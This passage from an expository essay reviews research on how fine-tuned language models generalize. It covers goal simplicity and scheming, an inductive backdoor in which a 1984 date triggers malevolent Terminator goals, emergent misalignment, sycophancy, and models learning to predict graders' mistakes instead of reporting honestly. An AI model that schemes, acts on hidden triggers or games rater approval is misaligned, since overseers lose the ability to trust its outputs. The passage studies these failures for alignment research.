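Hubinger and colleagues apply this way of counting to language models. They measure a goal's complexity by the length of its description for a system that already has a good model of the world. By that measure, predicting the next word is a very simple goal, because nearly all the difficulty of prediction lies in knowing about the world. A model needs that knowledge to do well in pretraining whatever its goal is. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect enough training to replace cruder goals, such as producing grammatical sentences, with actual prediction.

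Hubinger and colleagues consider a goal like "satisfy human preferences" much more complex. Building people's preferences into a model's weights would take a great deal of information. A pointer to those preferences would be shorter, but Hubinger and colleagues think specifying where they are in the model's knowledge might still take many bits.

This conflicts with the 20-bit example, which assumes that "what people want" is already one item on the list. If it isn't, the pointer has to specify more, perhaps including whose preferences count and whether to go by what people ask for or what they would want after thinking it over.

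Even when the intended goal is next-word prediction, an unintended goal may be simpler. A model has to represent in some way where its data come from, and two models that agree on all the pretraining text could differ on this. One might predict whatever appears on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. Another might consider every process that could have produced its data, including simulated ones, and predict what the most likely one would produce next. Hubinger and colleagues want the first kind of model but think the second is probably simpler. They suggest collecting training data in as straightforward a way as possible, so that the first kind is short to describe.

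A prompt can tell a model what kind of text to predict, but a model fine-tuned on human feedback has to store that information in its weights. Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible, but uncertain, that a model fine-tuned this way remains a predictor that now predicts a helpful assistant. They worry that a full description of the right assistant could be longer than that of some simple goal that would also lead the model to behave well during training, which is the same argument made about scheming. They are more hopeful if training tends to keep a model close to where it started, since it starts as a predictor.

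### When the broader reading wins

Fine-tuning experiments show that models use concepts from pretraining, though not always the ones their trainers have in mind. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the user asked for a bird species and the answer was a 19th-century name no longer in use. The model then behaved in other conversations as if it were the 19th century. When asked, it said the US has 38 states, and it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

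This training could have produced three behaviors: a modern assistant, an assistant that is 19th-century only when the subject is birds, and an assistant that is 19th-century about everything. Betley and colleagues use Bayes' rule to compare them. As an illustration, if a modern assistant would give an outdated name one time in 100, each example provides about 6.6 bits of evidence against that behavior, and all 208 together provide about 1,380 bits. The other two behaviors fit every example equally well, so the data can't distinguish between them.

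Which of the two the model learns depends on which was more available to it beforehand. Betley and colleagues point out that GPT-4.1 had read many texts by 19th-century speakers, real and fictional, and presumably none by someone who speaks that way only about birds. They also trained it for only three passes over a small set of examples, using a method that changes the weights very little, so the model probably stayed close to the concepts it already had. They offer this explanation after seeing the results, and they doubt that a general theory for predicting such results will be easy to find.

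In another of their experiments, the model's behavior contradicted the training data more directly. They trained GPT-4.1 on the protective goals of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. The training examples showed only good goals, but when the model was told in a prompt that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the malevolent goals of that film's robot. Naming the character may have been the shortest way to describe all the examples, and the character's behavior depends on the year. A reader of the post replied that the training goals were specific enough for anyone who knew the films to recognize.

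Betley and colleagues found that the bird-name effect was much weaker in an open-weight model than in GPT-4.1, and not significant in Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and a 4-billion-parameter model, Gemma-3-4b, on 600 such examples and then asked general questions. A language model acting as judge found a 19th-century persona in 8.1 percent of Qwen's answers and at most 10 percent of Gemma's. Those rates may be too high. When a rater checked 220 answers that the judge had counted in other Gemma runs, only 55.5 percent showed a coherent persona. Broad readings could become more common as models grow, but GPT-4.1 differs from the small models in training as well as size.

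Harmful training data have a similar effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A model trained to give bad answers on one subject, such as medicine, starts giving malicious answers on others. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* compares two solutions that fit such data, misbehaving only on the training subject and misbehaving everywhere. Models could learn the narrow solution, but the general one was more stable and more efficient. A research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, explains that the researchers had to penalize changes in the model's behavior on other subjects to get the narrow solution. With the penalty, the models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally.

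These results fit Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, in which training favors the solution that produces the same output with smaller weights. But in grokking the designers wanted the general solution, while here a trainer who wanted only old bird names, or a researcher who wanted bad advice only about medicine, would have preferred the narrow one.

A more systematic study found little effect of size on how far behavior spreads. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice or on sycophantic answers, which agree with the user excessively. They compared how often a model showed the behavior on the training subject, $p_{\text{in}}$, with how often it did so on another subject, $p_{\text{out}}$. The two rates followed a straight line after a standard transformation:

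$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With the invented values $a = -1$ and $b = 0.6$, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50 percent of medical questions would give them to about 16 percent of questions on the other subject. If the medical rate were 84 percent, the rate on the other subject would be about 34 percent.

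For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted all five models. So when a larger and a smaller model learned the behavior equally well in training, the larger one didn't generalize it noticeably further, at least within this narrow range of sizes. There were exceptions, such as unsafe advice about extreme sports, where one model's slope was 0.16 when the test subject was medicine and the others' were between 0.39 and 0.66.

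Changing the strength of weight decay altered the slopes by at most 0.13, though one might expect a larger effect if the broad solution spreads because it needs smaller weights. Which layers were trained mattered more. Training only the last three layers on medical advice gave a slope of 0.37 for do-it-yourself questions, while training only the first three gave 0.63. But layer depth made little difference for sycophancy, which appeared about as often on new subjects as on the training subject.

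Designers apparently can't reliably predict when a network will learn the broader reading. If they could, it might not matter that this sometimes happens. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine learning researchers to predict which behavior a dataset would cause outside its own subject. The 64 datasets varied in how surprising their effects were. The researchers were right in 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A leading language model was right in 86 percent on the same datasets.

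### The raters' approval is also a concept

Human feedback contains wrong answers, unlike the bird names, so Christiano's worry about models that predict people is also the main objection to the idea that pretraining makes the intended goal easy to learn. A model trained on human writing has a concept of what people approve of, and a goal that refers to this concept might be no more complex than one that refers to honesty, while fitting the ratings better.

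In the earlier example of graders who make predictable mistakes on 1 percent of questions, a model of the graders took 1,000 more bits to describe than honest reporting, so predicting the graders became the shorter solution after about 12,400 questions. If pretraining had already taught the model most of what it needs to know about the graders, cutting the difference to 100 bits, the switch would come after about 1,240 questions. If referring to the graders took the same number of bits as referring to honesty, predicting the graders would be 8 bits shorter after 100 questions. With a bias of strength $\beta = 1$, predicting the graders would then be about 250 times as likely as honesty.

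The calculation assumes that the model's concept of the graders can predict which questions they get wrong. If it predicts only half of their mistakes, honesty needs only half as many extra bits. Random mistakes wouldn't favor either goal, because neither concept could predict them.

### Strong models with weak supervisors

Researchers can test whether a pretrained model learns the intended task or its supervisor's mistakes, as long as they know the right answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small language model in place of human raters. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. Then they compared the larger model with a copy trained on correct labels. The models came from the GPT-4 family and shared a pretraining dataset, but their training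 compute varied by a factor of about ten million.

Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{best possible} - \text{supervisor}}$$

"Best possible" is the score of a copy of the student trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent and the copy 90 percent, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly recovers none of it.

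| Task | Share recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | rises |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models are close in size | falls |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% | changes little |

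Students did better than their supervisors in almost every setting, so they weren't simply learning to predict the supervisors' labels. Much like the optimists, Burns and colleagues argue that a pretrained model already has good representations of the task, so the supervisor doesn't need to teach it, only to elicit it.

Students did worst on the preference task, which is also the most relevant to alignment because the intended goal was to predict people's judgments. If human approval were as easy to point to as the objection assumes, a student should have had little trouble learning it from imperfect labels. This suggests that the approval of particular raters is not a single ready-made concept, which supports Hubinger and colleagues' view that a pointer to human preferences could be long. The result also weakens the objection a little, since a proxy that is hard to point to isn't easy to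 learn either. Burns and colleagues got their best result on this task by training the student further on the text, without labels, before fine-tuning it. This may have worked by making the relevant concept easier to find.

Students copied some of their supervisors' errors, because they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 percent of questions and the student agrees with it on 80 percent. At most 70 points of that agreement can come from questions both got right, so the student gave the supervisor's wrong answer on at least 10 percent of questions. In the preference task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then began to fall before it had seen the whole dataset once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 points more of the gap on that task and about 15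 points more on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to memorize them. Sagawa and colleagues found the opposite for upweighted classifiers, where larger networks memorized exceptions and relied on the shortcut. The difference may be in what was easy to learn, since pretraining gives a model a concept of the language task but no reason to form one of a particular smaller model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues suspect that pretrained models struggle to fit such errors, at least when fine-tuning data are limited. In preliminary experiments with different kinds of mistakes, students did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate.

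Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student fitted to its supervisor's labels should end up imitating the supervisor perfectly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by proving bounds on the student's error. The student is limited mainly by the quality of the supervisor and by the training objective, and it will overfit to the supervisor's labels if it trains for too long. In one setting, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount by which the two disagree. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. In this kind of fine-tuning, longer training therefore tends to move a model away from the intended task and toward what its supervisor would say.

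Burns and colleagues countered this by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. In a few cases the student agreed more with the correct answers than with the labels it was trained on. The term slightly hurt smaller students, presumably because their knowledge was less reliable. Rewarding confidence helps only if the student's own predictions are closer to the intended task than the labels are.

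Across seven of the language tasks, the largest student models did about as well on many of them with a short prompt and five correctly labeled examples as they did after fine-tuning. Five yes-or-no labels carry at most 5 bits, which would narrow a million equally available concepts to about 31,000. So either the prompt's wording gave most of the information about which concept was intended, or that concept was already far more available than the others. In both cases, the designers benefited from people having already described the task in words.

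Burns and colleagues list two ways in which their setup may be easier than the real problem. First, future models will probably have clear representations of human behavior, including human mistakes, so imitating human raters could be much easier than imitating a small language model. Second, the student models' pretraining text already contained human-level answers to tasks like these. For a task that no person does well, such as checking a million lines of complicated code, the pretraining text may contain no good examples of the intended behavior, and the model's concept of it could be harder to elicit. The model would still have a concept of what a reviewer would accept.
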